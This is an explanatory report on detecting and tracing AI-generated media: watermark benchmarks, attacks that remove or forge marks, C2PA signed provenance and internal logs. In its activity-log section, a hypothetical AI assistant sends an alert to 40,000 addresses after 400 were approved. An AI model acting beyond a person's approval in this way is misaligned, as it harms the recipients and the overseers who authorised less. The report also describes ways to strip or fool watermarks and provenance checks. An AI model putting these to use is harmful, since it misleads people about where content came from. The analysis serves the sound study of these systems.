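A checker that already knows which payload to expect can tolerate some wrong bits, much as the text detector accepts a text with some red tokens. For a 256-bit payload, Kazempourradi and colleagues required 167 matching bits; random bits would match that many less than once in a million times. At strength 0.15, every compressed image passed this test. A checker that has to read an unknown payload needs either every bit to be correct or a code that repairs errors. TrustMark, which uses such a code, returned the exact payload from every compressed image at its default strength. ChunkySeal, which tries to carry 1,024 bits, recovered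 all of them in only 3.5% of images.

### What survives editing

Compression, moderate resizing, blurring and brightness changes did little harm to the better image watermarks, but cropping defeated some of them. When Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped pictures to half their width and height, leaving a quarter of the area, TrustMark and Video Seal recovered about half the bits, no better than guessing. PixelSeal at strength 0.15 still recovered 82.6%. The Watermark Anything Model, which carries only 32 bits and looks for marked regions within a picture, recovered 96.4%. TrustMark failed even when the crop kept 70% of the width and height. Whether the cropped flood picture keeps its watermark therefore depends on which method the generator's company chose and how much of the picture the person cut away.

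Audio results also depend on the version of a method. The base version of AudioSeal recovered 99.7% of bits after ordinary MP3 compression, and 99.9% after conversion to the sampling rate of a traditional telephone line and back. The streaming version did equally well with MP3 but fell to 50.5% after the telephone conversion, because it puts most of its pattern at frequencies that the conversion removes.

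In video, a stronger pattern can be less robust. Video Seal recovered every bit after standard compression at strength 0.4 but only 95.4% at strength 1.1, because compression damages a very strong pattern and the developers had not trained the decoder at that strength. These results come from six 2.5-second clips, which are too few to compare video methods precisely.

In another part of the benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues applied harsher alterations, including rotation, overlays, speed changes and simulated re-recording. They compared one watermark per medium with fingerprints, which match a copy to a stored record. The table shows the share of altered copies each method handled successfully, with one representative fingerprint for each medium.

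| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | 92% | 62% | 92% |

The percentages depend on which edits the researchers chose, so they do not estimate how many marks survive on the internet. AudioSeal, for example, returned the complete payload from 97.8% of recordings after MP3 compression but from 24% across the harsher set of edits, and its mark never survived a change of pitch or speed. The video figure also comes from an easier test, in which the checker was given the expected payload.

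For images, the two methods often failed on different copies. The watermark coped better with noise, added text and a simulated photograph of a screen, and the fingerprint with padding and slight rotation. Neither worked on a picture placed inside a screenshot of a larger page. A screenshot of the city's website therefore interferes with detection much less if the person sharing it trims it to the picture.

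Results for re-recording are less certain because the benchmark simulated it in software, and recording a screen or loudspeaker with a real phone may give different results. The benchmark also leaves out closed systems such as Google's image watermark, so it provides little evidence of how well the marks from the largest commercial generators survive.

### Genuine photographs that test positive

The risk of a false positive depends as much on the detector's rule as on the watermark. TrustMark's own detector reports a mark whenever its error-correcting code finds a valid payload. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested it on unmarked images, using the original and three lightly edited copies of each. The detector reported a mark in at least one of the four versions for 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, depending on the TrustMark variant. These false positives occur because random bits sometimes fall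 close enough to a valid payload for the code to correct them into one.

When the researchers instead compared the same readings with one expected payload, they had no false matches. However, 85 images can only show that the rate is probably below 4.2%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they would have needed 3,688 unmarked images with no false matches. The one-in-a-million figure is theoretical and assumes that unmarked images produce bits as random as coin tosses. The readings were consistent with this assumption.

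Someone who checks a resident's photograph of the flood usually doesn't know which payload to look for. The checker could compare the reading with every payload in a company's registry, but each comparison adds another chance of a false match. With a million registered payloads, a rule that gives a false match once in a million comparisons could produce about one for every unmarked photograph. A large registry therefore needs a much stricter rule, which a short payload cannot meet. Even a perfect match of AudioSeal's 16 bits happens by chance about once in 65,000 comparisons.

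Two computers can also read the same file differently. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that one or two bits differed between an Intel-type server and an Apple laptop in 2 of 13 files, because the machines converted the video's colours slightly differently. A strict threshold absorbs such errors, but they could change a borderline result.

### Removal and forgery

Routine edits are an easier test than deliberate attacks, so survival rates under routine editing are weak evidence of how well a watermark resists deliberate removal. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that regenerating an image can remove invisible watermarks from its pixels. They also cite Jiang and colleagues, who evaded detection with image changes less visible than those from ordinary compression.

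Text watermarks resist scattered edits fairly well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text made entirely of green tokens. If someone who knows the splitting rule changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way, at least 600 green tokens remain and z is still about 6.3. But few real texts start with every token green. A complete rewrite also replaces most of the tokens the count depends on.

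Markers can also be forged. Souverain describes people who imitate a company's watermark to attribute offensive text to its model. Somebody could also add a generator's watermark to a genuine photograph of the flood and then "expose" it as synthetic. This is a reversal attack, which makes authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. Even a perfectly accurate detector would mislead people about the photograph's origin, because the watermark in it would be real.

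### The theoretical limit

No watermark can be completely resistant to removal if two assumptions hold. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2024 for what they call strong watermarks. A watermark is strong in their sense if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. Their assumptions are these:

- The attacker can tell whether an altered version is still as good as the original.
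- The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and a long series of such changes can lead to almost any other good version.

In the proof, the attacker keeps making acceptable small changes until the result is close to a random choice among all good versions. A detector with few false positives must treat nearly all of those versions as unmarked, or it would also flag good content from other sources. The final version therefore almost certainly passes as unmarked. The attacker does not need the key or a description of the watermark.

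The assumptions are plausible for everyday prose and illustrations, where judging quality is easier than producing it. They are less plausible for a long technical document whose errors the attacker can't spot, or for content with very few acceptable versions. The theorem also doesn't measure how much effort removal takes. A watermark that takes an hour of skilled work to remove is not strong in this sense, but most people who share a picture will never make the effort. Susser and colleagues defend imperfect watermarks on these grounds, arguing that they make deception slower and more expensive.

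### Public and secret detectors

A watermark is useful only to people who can check for it, but giving more people access to the detector makes the watermark easier to attack. In most current methods, the detector uses the same key as the generator. If a company published the detector with its key, anyone could mark content as if it came from that company.

The company can instead keep the key on its own server and let the public submit content for checking. Google does this with SynthID, and OpenAI has launched a public tool that looks for SynthID, C2PA records and other watermarks that OpenAI has not described. Keeping the key on a server prevents people from copying it, but an attacker can submit many altered versions of the same content and learn from the results which changes defeat the detector. Leibowicz and colleagues, whom Susser and colleagues cite, call this the "detection dilemma":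 a detector becomes less effective as more people gain access to it. Researchers are working on methods that use separate keys for marking and checking, but Susser and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that such watermarks are unlikely to be very robust.

Anthropic controls access to its detection service more tightly, giving it only to selected users, including businesses that must check their own Claude output to meet EU rules. It plans to widen access over time. Most people therefore can't test a text for Claude's mark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. A newspaper without access, for example, has to ask Anthropic or do without the evidence.

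Whether to offer a public detection service depends on which mistake would do more harm. A public service suits images, because newsrooms and ordinary users often need a quick answer and a long payload can keep false positives low. It is less suitable for short texts, because the scores are uncertain and teachers and employers may not know how to interpret them.

### Models that leave no mark

Even a perfect watermark detector cannot identify content from a system that never applied a watermark. Some companies have had commercial reasons not to use one. Fábrega and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI decided in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text, partly because it feared people would use the product less.

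Hidden markers are harder to enforce on open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The green-list method and SynthID both add their markers when the software chooses the next token, a step separate from the model's calculations, so a person who controls the software can leave the marker out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that the provider's rules and usage logs do not carry over to local copies either. Meta reported more than a billion downloads of its open Llama models by March 2025.

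Researchers have tried to build the watermark into the model's weights. One approach trains a new model on the output of a watermarked one, so that it learns to reproduce the pattern. Another adds small random changes to the weights and keeps a secret record of them. Souverain considers this direction promising because such marks may survive when users compress or retrain the model. But Souverain also compared the main families of text watermarks against four criteria from the EU AI Act: effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. None met all four. Marks in the weights also wouldn't help identify text from the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

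### Measuring a population instead of judging one item

In August 2026, Susser and colleagues argued that critics judge watermarks against the wrong purpose, and proposed using them to estimate how much AI content circulates on a platform or at an institution. Epidemiologists similarly test wastewater to follow a disease without testing each person. A university could estimate how much of its students' work comes from AI and then redesign its assessments, without accusing any student.

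The arithmetic supports the basic idea. Suppose a university collects 1,000 answers of 40 tokens each, and a watermarked model wrote 100 of them. Unmarked answers contain 20 green tokens on average and marked ones contain 26, as in the short flood warning. The whole collection has about 20,600 green tokens out of 40,000, where chance would give 20,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The z-score is 6, although hardly any single answer would give a reliable result. The university could estimate that the model wrote 10% of the answers, give or take about 3 percentage points.

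However, this estimate depends on the accuracy of both averages. If students edit the AI's answers and remove half of the extra green tokens, marked answers will average 23. The same total of 20,600 would then mean that 200 answers came from the AI, a true share of 20%. Susser and colleagues say that watermarks largely come calibrated, because the same provider inserts and detects them. That is true of text as it leaves the model, but the provider does not know how much people edit it afterwards.

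Phrases that many students use can also distort the result. If these phrases happen to be green and raise the average of human-written answers from 20 to 20.2, the university will find about 3% AI content in a collection that has none. Collecting more answers will not correct this error, but the university could reduce it by counting each repeated phrase once across the whole collection, or by running the detector on answers written before students had access to AI.

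Unmarked models are a problem for this approach too, because the estimate covers only systems whose marks the university can detect. Susser and colleagues reply that a few large companies supply most AI content, so their cooperation would cover most of it. They may be right about the overall level of AI use, but trends are harder to interpret, because a falling estimate could mean that students use AI less or that they have switched to an unmarked model. They expect less evasion when nobody faces punishment, which is plausible, but they offer hypothetical scenarios and no measurements.

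A population estimate also requires a representative sample. A university can sample its students' work because it holds that work, but outsiders can't draw a representative sample of a social network's posts without the company's help, and the company may not want to publish the estimate.

The proposal is most persuasive for short or heavily edited text, where verdicts on single items are weakest. A long unedited text, or an image with a 256-bit payload, can give strong evidence by itself. A newspaper deciding whether to print the flood picture needs to know whether that particular picture came from AI, regardless of the share of AI images on the platform.

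## What does signed provenance prove?

A valid signature proves who signed a set of statements about a file and that the signed content has not changed since, but not that the statements are true. Forging a signature is practically impossible as long as the signer keeps its secret key safe. The statements are stored in a manifest, which can hold much more information than a watermark, such as the software that made the file, when it was made, and every later edit.

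### Inside a manifest

C2PA (2026) sets out the rules for manifests in version 2.3 of its technical specification. The table shows what the manifest for the flooded street might contain.

| Element | In the flooded-street file | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Statements ("assertions") | An AI model created the image; the name of the software; perhaps a thumbnail | Describe the file's origin and edits |
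| Exact hash of the file | A 256-bit code computed from the file's bytes | Ties the statements to this file |
| Claim | A list of the statements, with a hash of each | Gathers everything into one record for signing |
| Signature | A code that the generator's company computes from the claim with its secret key | Reveals later changes to the claim |
| Certificate | A signed document in which a certificate authority confirms whose public key this is | Connects the key to a name |
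| Time-stamp | A signed confirmation from an independent time-stamping authority | Shows that the signature existed by a certain time |

The generator's software adds the watermark before it hashes the finished file, because the watermark changes the pixels. The hash excludes the manifest's own bytes, since a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself. The software then hashes each statement, lists these hashes in the claim and signs the claim. If someone later changes "created by AI" to "taken with a camera", the statement no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they also update the hash in the claim, the signature check fails.

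The program that checks a file, called a validator, keeps its own copy of the trust list rather than reading it from the file. The list contains certificate authorities, and the validator accepts signers whose certificates lead back to one of them. According to C2PA, every validator must recognise the C2PA Trust List, although organisations can add authorities of their own. A separate list covers time-stamping authorities.

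### The checks, step by step

The specification does not fix one order for all the checks, but some depend on others. A validator could examine the flooded-street file like this:

1. It looks for a manifest inside the file, and then at any web address that the file gives for one. If the file contains several manifests from successive edits, the last one applies to the current content.
2. It reads the claim and confirms that there is only one and that no required field is missing.
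3. It checks that the time-stamp belongs to this signature and comes from a listed authority. If not, the validator ignores the time-stamp and uses the current time instead.
4. It follows the chain from the company's certificate to an authority on the trust list, and checks that the certificate was in date at the time from step 3.
5. It verifies the signature with the company's public key.
6. It looks for evidence that the authority has revoked the certificate, which means withdrawing it before its expiry date.
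7. It recomputes the hash of each statement and compares it with the claim.
8. It checks the manifests of any earlier versions or component pictures, which C2PA calls ingredients.
9. It recomputes the hash of the file and compares it with the one in the manifest.

C2PA grades a manifest as "Well-Formed", "Valid" or "Trusted". A Valid manifest is intact and its signature verifies, but only a Trusted one comes from a signer on the validator's lists. A forger can make a certificate with any name on it, so a Valid manifest alone doesn't prove who signed it. In the rest of this section, a file "validates" only if its manifest is Trusted and its hash matches.

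### Four tests

Suppose an employee of the press office darkens one pixel and saves the picture with the old manifest still attached. The new hash is completely different, so step 9 fails. A malicious edit and a harmless resize produce the same failure, and the hash doesn't show how much changed or where. The failure also doesn't show whether someone edited the picture or attached another file's manifest to it.

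Adding an honest AI label to a picture can therefore invalidate its provenance data, even when that data is accurate. The city's website avoids this by displaying the "AI" icon over the picture without changing the file. If the press office had pasted the icon into the pixels with ordinary software, the file would no longer validate. Editing programs that support C2PA avoid this problem by writing a new manifest and keeping the old one as an ingredient. A validator can still check the old signature, but it cannot recheck the original hash because the original pixels are gone. It has to rely on the editing program's signed record that the earlier version passed that check.

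A screenshot creates a new file with no manifest to check, though a surviving watermark can sometimes lead back to a stored copy. Text can lose its record in a similar way. Version 2.3 provides a method for embedding a manifest in plain text, but if someone copies only one paragraph, the validator must reject whatever remains of the manifest.

**Someone signs a false statement.** Suppose an editing program with a recognised certificate lets users describe a picture's origin from a menu. A user chooses "taken with a camera" for the synthetic flood, the program signs that statement, and the file validates. No check in the list compares the statement with what happened in the street. This is deliberate, since C2PA's principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". A false statement can also be an honest mistake, such as when a camera set to the wrong date signs that date.

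A thief who copies a camera maker's signing key can sign the synthetic flood image as a photograph, and the signature will be mathematically identical to one from the maker. The image will pass validation until the certificate authority revokes the certificate and the validator receives the updated revocation status.

Validators do not always check the second condition. To check whether a certificate has been revoked, a validator can use a status report that the signer's software stored in the manifest, or it can ask the authority online. The online query is optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. A validator that skips the query records this as information, not as a failure. If a certificate offers no way to look up its status, the validator must assume it has not been revoked.

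Time-stamps help limit the damage from a stolen signing key, because an authority can revoke a certificate from a particular moment and leave earlier signatures valid. But a thief who signs before anyone notices the theft can also obtain a genuine time-stamp and a genuine report that the certificate is in good standing. A validator that relies on this stored report and never goes online will keep accepting the forgery. The same revocation can also invalidate an honest photographer's signatures on all pictures that have no time-stamp.

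### What a valid signature establishes

If the flooded-street file validates, a newspaper can conclude that someone with access to the company's key sealed these statements about this file, and that the content covered by the hash has not changed since. A trusted time-stamp also gives the latest time at which the signing could have happened. Each part of this conclusion is narrower than it may appear:

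- **Who signed.** The certificate names the company behind the generator, so residents learn nothing about the press office from it. The press office could add a second signed manifest recording that it published the picture, and this would not affect the pixels.
- **What they stated.** A claim can list statements that the signer made and statements that its software only gathered from elsewhere. A reader should give the signer less credit for the second kind.
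- **What is unchanged.** The hash can leave out other parts of the file besides the manifest, such as descriptive metadata. The validator must report such gaps, but the file still passes.

### Signing in a data centre and in a camera

The value of a signature also depends on how hard it is to make the signing system sign something false. When a generator runs in a data centre, its company controls every step from the model to the signature. The company can keep the key on a guarded machine, and its servers can fetch a time-stamp and a certificate status report immediately. An attacker has to break in or find an accomplice. A camera is more exposed because the attacker may be its owner, who can take it apart and experiment for months.

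An offline camera can't obtain a trusted time-stamp when it takes a picture. Software can add one later, but a later time-stamp shows only that the signed photograph existed by then. If nobody adds one, the manifest stops validating when the certificate expires, even if the photograph is genuine. Young and colleagues conclude that signatures from conventional offline cameras and recorders cannot support high-confidence results, and that these devices need secure hardware.

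Secure hardware usually means an isolated area of the device's chip, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. The chip creates the signing key there and never releases it, so other software can request a signature but cannot read the key. This protects against key theft. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) recounts how the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware (built-in software) of Canon and Nikon cameras and compromised both makers' image authentication systems.

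Protecting the key is not enough if the enclave signs whatever it receives. In most phones and cameras, the sensor sends its data to the processor without encryption or proof of origin. Jang points out that commercially available adapters can convert a computer's video output into the signal a camera sensor would send. An attacker could use one to feed a synthetic image of a flood into a real phone, and a signing app would sign it as a photograph. Jang calls this "garbage in, gospel out" and proposes that the sensor and processor authenticate each other, encrypt the image data between them, and process and sign the picture inside the protected area.

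This design would stop someone from substituting an image inside the device, but not from photographing a sharp print or a good screen. The sensor really does record that light, so the signature is correct. A secure camera can provide valuable evidence that a picture came through its sensor at a certain time, but it cannot show that the street in the picture was under water.

C2PA tries to make these differences in security visible through its conformance programme, which assesses products that create manifests, products that validate them, and certificate authorities. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the industry group that promotes the standard, applicants sign a legal agreement and document how they generate and store keys and prevent abuse. C2PA then adds accepted products to a public list.

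The programme has two assurance levels. Level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware-backed ones, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* by the certificate seller SSL.com. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The signing certificate includes the level, so a validator can distinguish a well-protected phone from a less protected one. Viewers see that difference only if the website or app shows it. Young and colleagues advise platforms to look for ways to show it, so that people do not rely too heavily on weakly protected signatures.

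### Nikon's revoked certificates

A signing system can fail without anyone stealing a key, as Nikon's did in 2025. In late August, Nikon released firmware that added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way past the authenticity check. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that he misused the multiple exposure function, which combines several shots into one picture.

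Nikon confirmed the flaw on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). About two weeks later, it wrote to registered users that it would stop issuing certificates. It also decided to revoke every C2PA certificate it had already issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Horshack made the forgeries as a demonstration, not to deceive the public.

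The revocation did not fully solve the problem. heise online's *Photo news* reports Horshack's finding that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) makes the same point in its title. A camera maker can have its certificates revoked, but it cannot make every website check their status. The sites may have skipped the online query or used an older copy of the status information. Revoking every certificate could also affect genuine photographs by Nikon's customers.

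Secure hardware alone might not have prevented this failure, because the camera's software allowed the misuse and an enclave that trusted that software would have signed the same picture. An assurance level describes how confident one can be that a product signs only what its designers intended, and here the designers had apparently overlooked one of the camera's features.

### How well the main criticisms hold up

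Fritz completed the study for the European Commission in October 2025, before C2PA version 2.3 appeared. Fritz praises signed provenance in principle but lists several objections to C2PA. The table compares these objections with version 2.3 and the conformance programme.

| Criticism | Current position | What remains of the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to verify the statements | The programme assesses how products create and protect manifests | Nobody checks individual statements |
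| Expired certificates pass | A validator must reject an expired certificate unless a trusted time-stamp shows that the signing took place before expiry | Very little |
| Revoked certificates pass | A validator must reject a certificate that it finds to be revoked | The online check is optional |
| Certificates are expensive | Validators may let users add signers whom they know | Wide acceptance still requires a certificate from a listed authority |
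| Manifests are too large | Software can compress them or store them elsewhere | Some file types cannot use compression |
| Checking a file exposes the reader | A manifest inside the file needs no download | Online status checks and manifests stored elsewhere can reveal who is checking what |
| Vendors control who is trusted | C2PA publishes its trust list and its rules for certificate authorities | One industry coalition still decides who is on the default list |
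| The standard is too complicated | The programme tests whether products follow it | Version 2.3 has more than 70 codes for different validation failures |

The objection to expired certificates is the weakest. It is sensible to accept a signature time-stamped before the certificate expired, just as a contract remains valid after the notary who witnessed it retires. Otherwise, every signed photograph would lose its provenance within a few years.

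Fritz's objections about revocation and privacy are hard to resolve together. If C2PA made the online check compulsory, forgeries like Horshack's would be easier to stop, but certificate authorities could learn much more about what people read. Storing a status report in the manifest protects readers' privacy, but the report cannot reflect a theft or flaw discovered later. A reasonable compromise would be for newsrooms and large platforms to check online, since a query from a platform's server does not identify an individual reader.

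The size of the manifest matters mainly for small files. Fritz puts the typical manifest at more than 10 kilobytes, which adds about 0.3% to a 3-megabyte photograph but 50% to a 20-kilobyte thumbnail on a news page. C2PA recommends compressing the manifest when it is large and the content is small, but notes that compression does not work with the hashing method for one common family of media formats, which includes MP4 video.

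The conformance programme may make the cost problem worse for small developers, because it requires security documents and a legal agreement as well as a paid certificate. Version 2.3 partly addresses this by allowing validators to let users keep a private "address book" of signers. For example, a newspaper could add a freelance photographer whose certificate did not come from a listed authority. The photographer's pictures would then validate at that newspaper, but not elsewhere.

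### SEAL, a simpler rival

Fritz describes the Secure Evidence Attribution Label (SEAL) as an alternative that avoids several of these problems. SEAL signs a file's existing metadata fields, so it needs no complex new structure and its signatures are very small. The signer publishes the public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find websites.

To sign the picture of the flooded street with SEAL, the press office would put its public key in the DNS entry for the city's domain. A newspaper's software would read the domain name in the file, look up the key and verify the signature. A valid signature would show that someone with the city's private key signed the file, and that whoever controls the domain had published the matching public key. The press office would not need a certificate authority or a place on a trust list. Readers would also have more privacy,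 because a DNS lookup reveals the domain name but not which picture they are checking.

The drawback of this simplicity is that nobody vets the signers. A hoaxer could register a domain that resembles the city's and sign a false flood warning, and the signature would still verify. C2PA's authorities and conformance programme exist partly to screen out such signers and badly protected products. SEAL seems well suited to organisations with familiar web addresses but less suited to cameras, whose owners have no domain and whose value as evidence depends on someone having examined the hardware.

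### Photographers at risk, and people without a record

Signed provenance can endanger people who photograph abuses. Suppose that during the real flood a resident photographs police mistreating people at an evacuation point and sends the file to a newspaper. C2PA's example of a camera manifest includes the GPS location. If each camera also has its own certificate, anyone who holds two of its pictures can see that they came from the same device, and the maker may know who registered it. Nikon, for instance, was able to email each customer who had signed up for its service. Jang presents the link between a device's key and a registered owner as an advantage because it helps photographers prove authorship, but the same link could help the police find this resident.

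C2PA lists threats to human rights among the harms its design should prevent, and several technical features address them. C2PA states that creators and publishers always control whether to include provenance data and which data to include. The main signature does not need to name the photographer. A person's name belongs in a separate, optional statement with its own signature, as the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* explains. Through redaction, editing software can also remove sensitive statements, such as the location, from an earlier manifest without invalidating its signature.

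Redaction cannot remove the record of edits or the hash, and the camera's certificate remains in the old manifest. It also does not affect copies of the original file that the photographer has already sent. A newspaper that wants to protect its source would do better to discard the camera's manifest and sign the picture itself. Readers would then have to trust the newspaper's account of where the picture came from, because they could no longer check the camera's signature.

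Leaving the record out creates the second danger. If people come to expect signed photographs, police could dismiss the resident's picture simply because it has no manifest. This is most likely to happen to people who have older phones, use software from small developers, or removed the record for safety. Young and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend public education and research into how platforms display provenance, so that people do not discredit authentic pictures for lacking a record.

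These replies are weaker than the privacy measures because they depend on how other people behave. Software can treat a missing manifest as neutral, but it cannot make a court, an editor or a hostile official do the same. The freedom to omit provenance protects photographers only if omitting it carries no penalty. A newspaper can help by investigating an unsigned photograph and signing the version it publishes, but a resident who posts the picture without a newspaper lacks that support.

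## What can internal logs show?

Internal logs let a company check whether its own system probably generated an item, even after all marks on the item are gone. They also help investigators work out what an AI system did and who approved it. But the organisation that keeps the logs decides what goes into them and who can read them, and it often has a stake in what they show.

An output record is a copy of something the system generated, or a code computed from it. The company behind the generator could use one to recognise the cropped flood picture. An activity log records events such as the request, the model version, the system's actions in other software, the output and any human review. A councillor who wants to know how the picture got onto the city's website would need the press office's activity log.

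### Looking up a picture

The simplest output record is an exact hash of each finished file. An accidental match with an unrelated file is practically impossible, even among a billion records. However, the lookup finds only unaltered copies, so it fails if anyone crops, resizes or screenshots the picture.

Fingerprints tolerate small changes. One of the oldest kinds, the average hash, works like this:

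1. Software shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. It writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others.
3. To compare two pictures, it counts how many of the 64 bits differ and reports a match if the number is small.

Compression hardly changes the brightness of such large squares, so few bits flip. Cropping moves the street within the grid and can flip many. If the bits were random, two unrelated pictures would differ in five bits or fewer only about once in 2 trillion comparisons. But real pictures are much less varied. Many flood photographs show a bright sky above dark water, so their codes are similar.

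Newer fingerprints come from neural networks. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image fingerprinting methods, old and new, on registries of up to 98,985 pictures. Near-copies in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches. Some networks respond mainly to what a picture shows, so they may match two different photographs of the same object. A resident's genuine photograph of the flooded street could match the synthetic one, and the newspaper would wrongly conclude that AI had made it.

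As with watermark payloads, the risk of a false match grows with the size of the registry. If each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, searching a billion records for a picture the company never made produces one false match on average. If the comparisons are independent, about 63% of such searches would return at least one. The table shows the expected number of false matches per search.

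| Records searched | 1 in 10 million per comparison | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 | 0.001 |

Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that a service with millions of records needs a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million or lower. At that rate, the best method they tested found 75.5% of altered images, and the best one with a permissive licence found 65.0%. A registry of a billion images would need a much stricter matching rule, which would miss more altered copies.

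A company can reduce the number of false matches by searching fewer records. If the flood picture first appeared online on a Tuesday, the company can ignore everything it generated later. It can also ask an employee to compare the pictures, as Young and colleagues recommend, but then it has to store at least a thumbnail of each picture for the employee to look at, which takes up far more space than a short code. For these reasons, Young and colleagues regard fingerprinting as a tool for manually investigating high-risk cases and don't expect it to give high-confidence results.

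The company should also compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that watermarking changed the ISCC code, a standard fingerprint, so much that 62.0% of images no longer matched their unmarked versions.

Companies have published little about how well their lookups work. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video generator in 2025, it said its internal image and audio search tools could trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy, but it gave no error rates. Without knowing the false-match rate and the size of the registry, a newspaper cannot judge how much to trust a reported match.

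### Searching past text

An exact hash of a whole text is of little use, because changing one comma changes the hash. A company can instead hash every run of, say, eight consecutive words. A 200-word flood warning has 193 such runs. Replacing one word in the middle changes eight of them, and the other 185 still match. This method is good at finding copied passages, but a paraphrase can change nearly every run.

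In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed that providers store everything their models write and search it by meaning. When someone submits a text, software finds the stored output closest in meaning and reports a match if the two are similar enough. In a test with 15 million stored outputs, the method caught between 80% and 97% of paraphrased texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones. The software used to paraphrase those texts had reduced another detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

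A 1% error rate is still too high for many uses, including checking students' essays. A larger store would tend to raise the rate, since an ordinary essay on a popular topic is more likely to closely resemble a text in it.

Repeated paraphrasing also weakens the method. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut detection accuracy by 75%. Some of those misses may not be failures, because a text rewritten five times by software may no longer mean the same thing. According to the survey, only the model's owner can run such a search.

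Proofreading causes more trouble for internal logs than for watermarks. If a city employee asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a flood warning, the provider stores the whole corrected text as output, and a later search will find it even though a person wrote it. A malicious user could also ask a chatbot to repeat someone else's article and then "expose" the article as AI-written. The provider could detect this if it had kept the prompt, or if the stored output had a later date than the article.

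Searching past outputs has since become a supporting method. Krishna and colleagues hoped providers would combine it with watermarks and other detectors. According to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's summary of the EU code, logging suits text better and fingerprinting suits images and sound, but neither is enough alone. The services Google and Anthropic describe for detecting their models' text look for watermarks.

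### Reconstructing one decision

Activity logs matter most when an AI system acts. Suppose the press office has an assistant that can send flood alerts by email. The duty officer approves an alert to 400 riverside households, but the assistant sends it to 40,000 addresses across the city. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need at least the following fields, where a "tool call" is a request from the AI system to other software, such as a database.

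| Field | Entry for the flood alert | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Event number and time | Event 5812, 02:14:07 | The order of events |
| Requester and permissions | Duty officer's account, allowed to send alerts | Who started the task and with what authority |
| Model version, settings and standing instructions | The exact release and the text of the instructions | Which system acted, and under what rules |
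| Input and retrieved data | The officer's request and the address list of 3 March | What information the model had |
| Tool calls and results | A database query that returned 40,000 addresses | Where the error may have entered |
| Output | The text of the alert and the proposed recipients | What the model proposed |
| Approval | The officer accepted 400 recipients at 02:16 | What the person saw and agreed to |
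| Action and effect | The mail server accepted 40,000 messages | What happened |
| Later review | A supervisor sent a correction at 07:30 | Whether anyone noticed and responded |

Because the approval entry records the number of recipients, the investigator can tell whether the officer accepted the wrong list or the assistant ignored the right one. An entry containing only the word "approved" would not show which had happened.

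*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls such a record "decision–action lineage". The record runs from the source data through the model's recommendation to the decision, the action and its effects, with minimum fields for each stage. The paper also requires an entry whenever one AI agent hands work to another. Without that entry, two agents could each have a complete log of their own work, but nobody could tell what one had instructed the other to do.

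It is easy to read too much into some log fields. An approval entry records that someone clicked a button, and perhaps what was on the screen, but not whether they read it. Timestamps can suggest that they didn't, for example if the approval came two seconds after a long document appeared. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text is worth keeping as a clue, but it may leave out something that influenced the action.

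The log needs to record the actual outputs and tool results as well as the settings that produced them, because an operator cannot rely on rerunning the model to fill gaps. Most systems choose words partly at random, so the same input can lead to a different output, and the company may have since withdrawn the model.

### Making edits detectable

Someone with full access to an ordinary log can change an old entry without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes this harder. Each hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

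h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is an exact hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table shows a chain of three records from the night of the flood alert. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| i | Record | Original hash | Recomputed hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant drafts an alert | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Officer approves 400 recipients (later edited to 40,000) | 7be0 | 19d3 |
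| 3 | Assistant sends 40,000 messages | c852 | 60fa |

Suppose a manager changes "400" to "40,000" so that the officer seems to have approved the mistake. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 19d3 for record 2, but the log still contains 7be0. If the manager replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to record 3, whose hash, c852, depends on 7be0.

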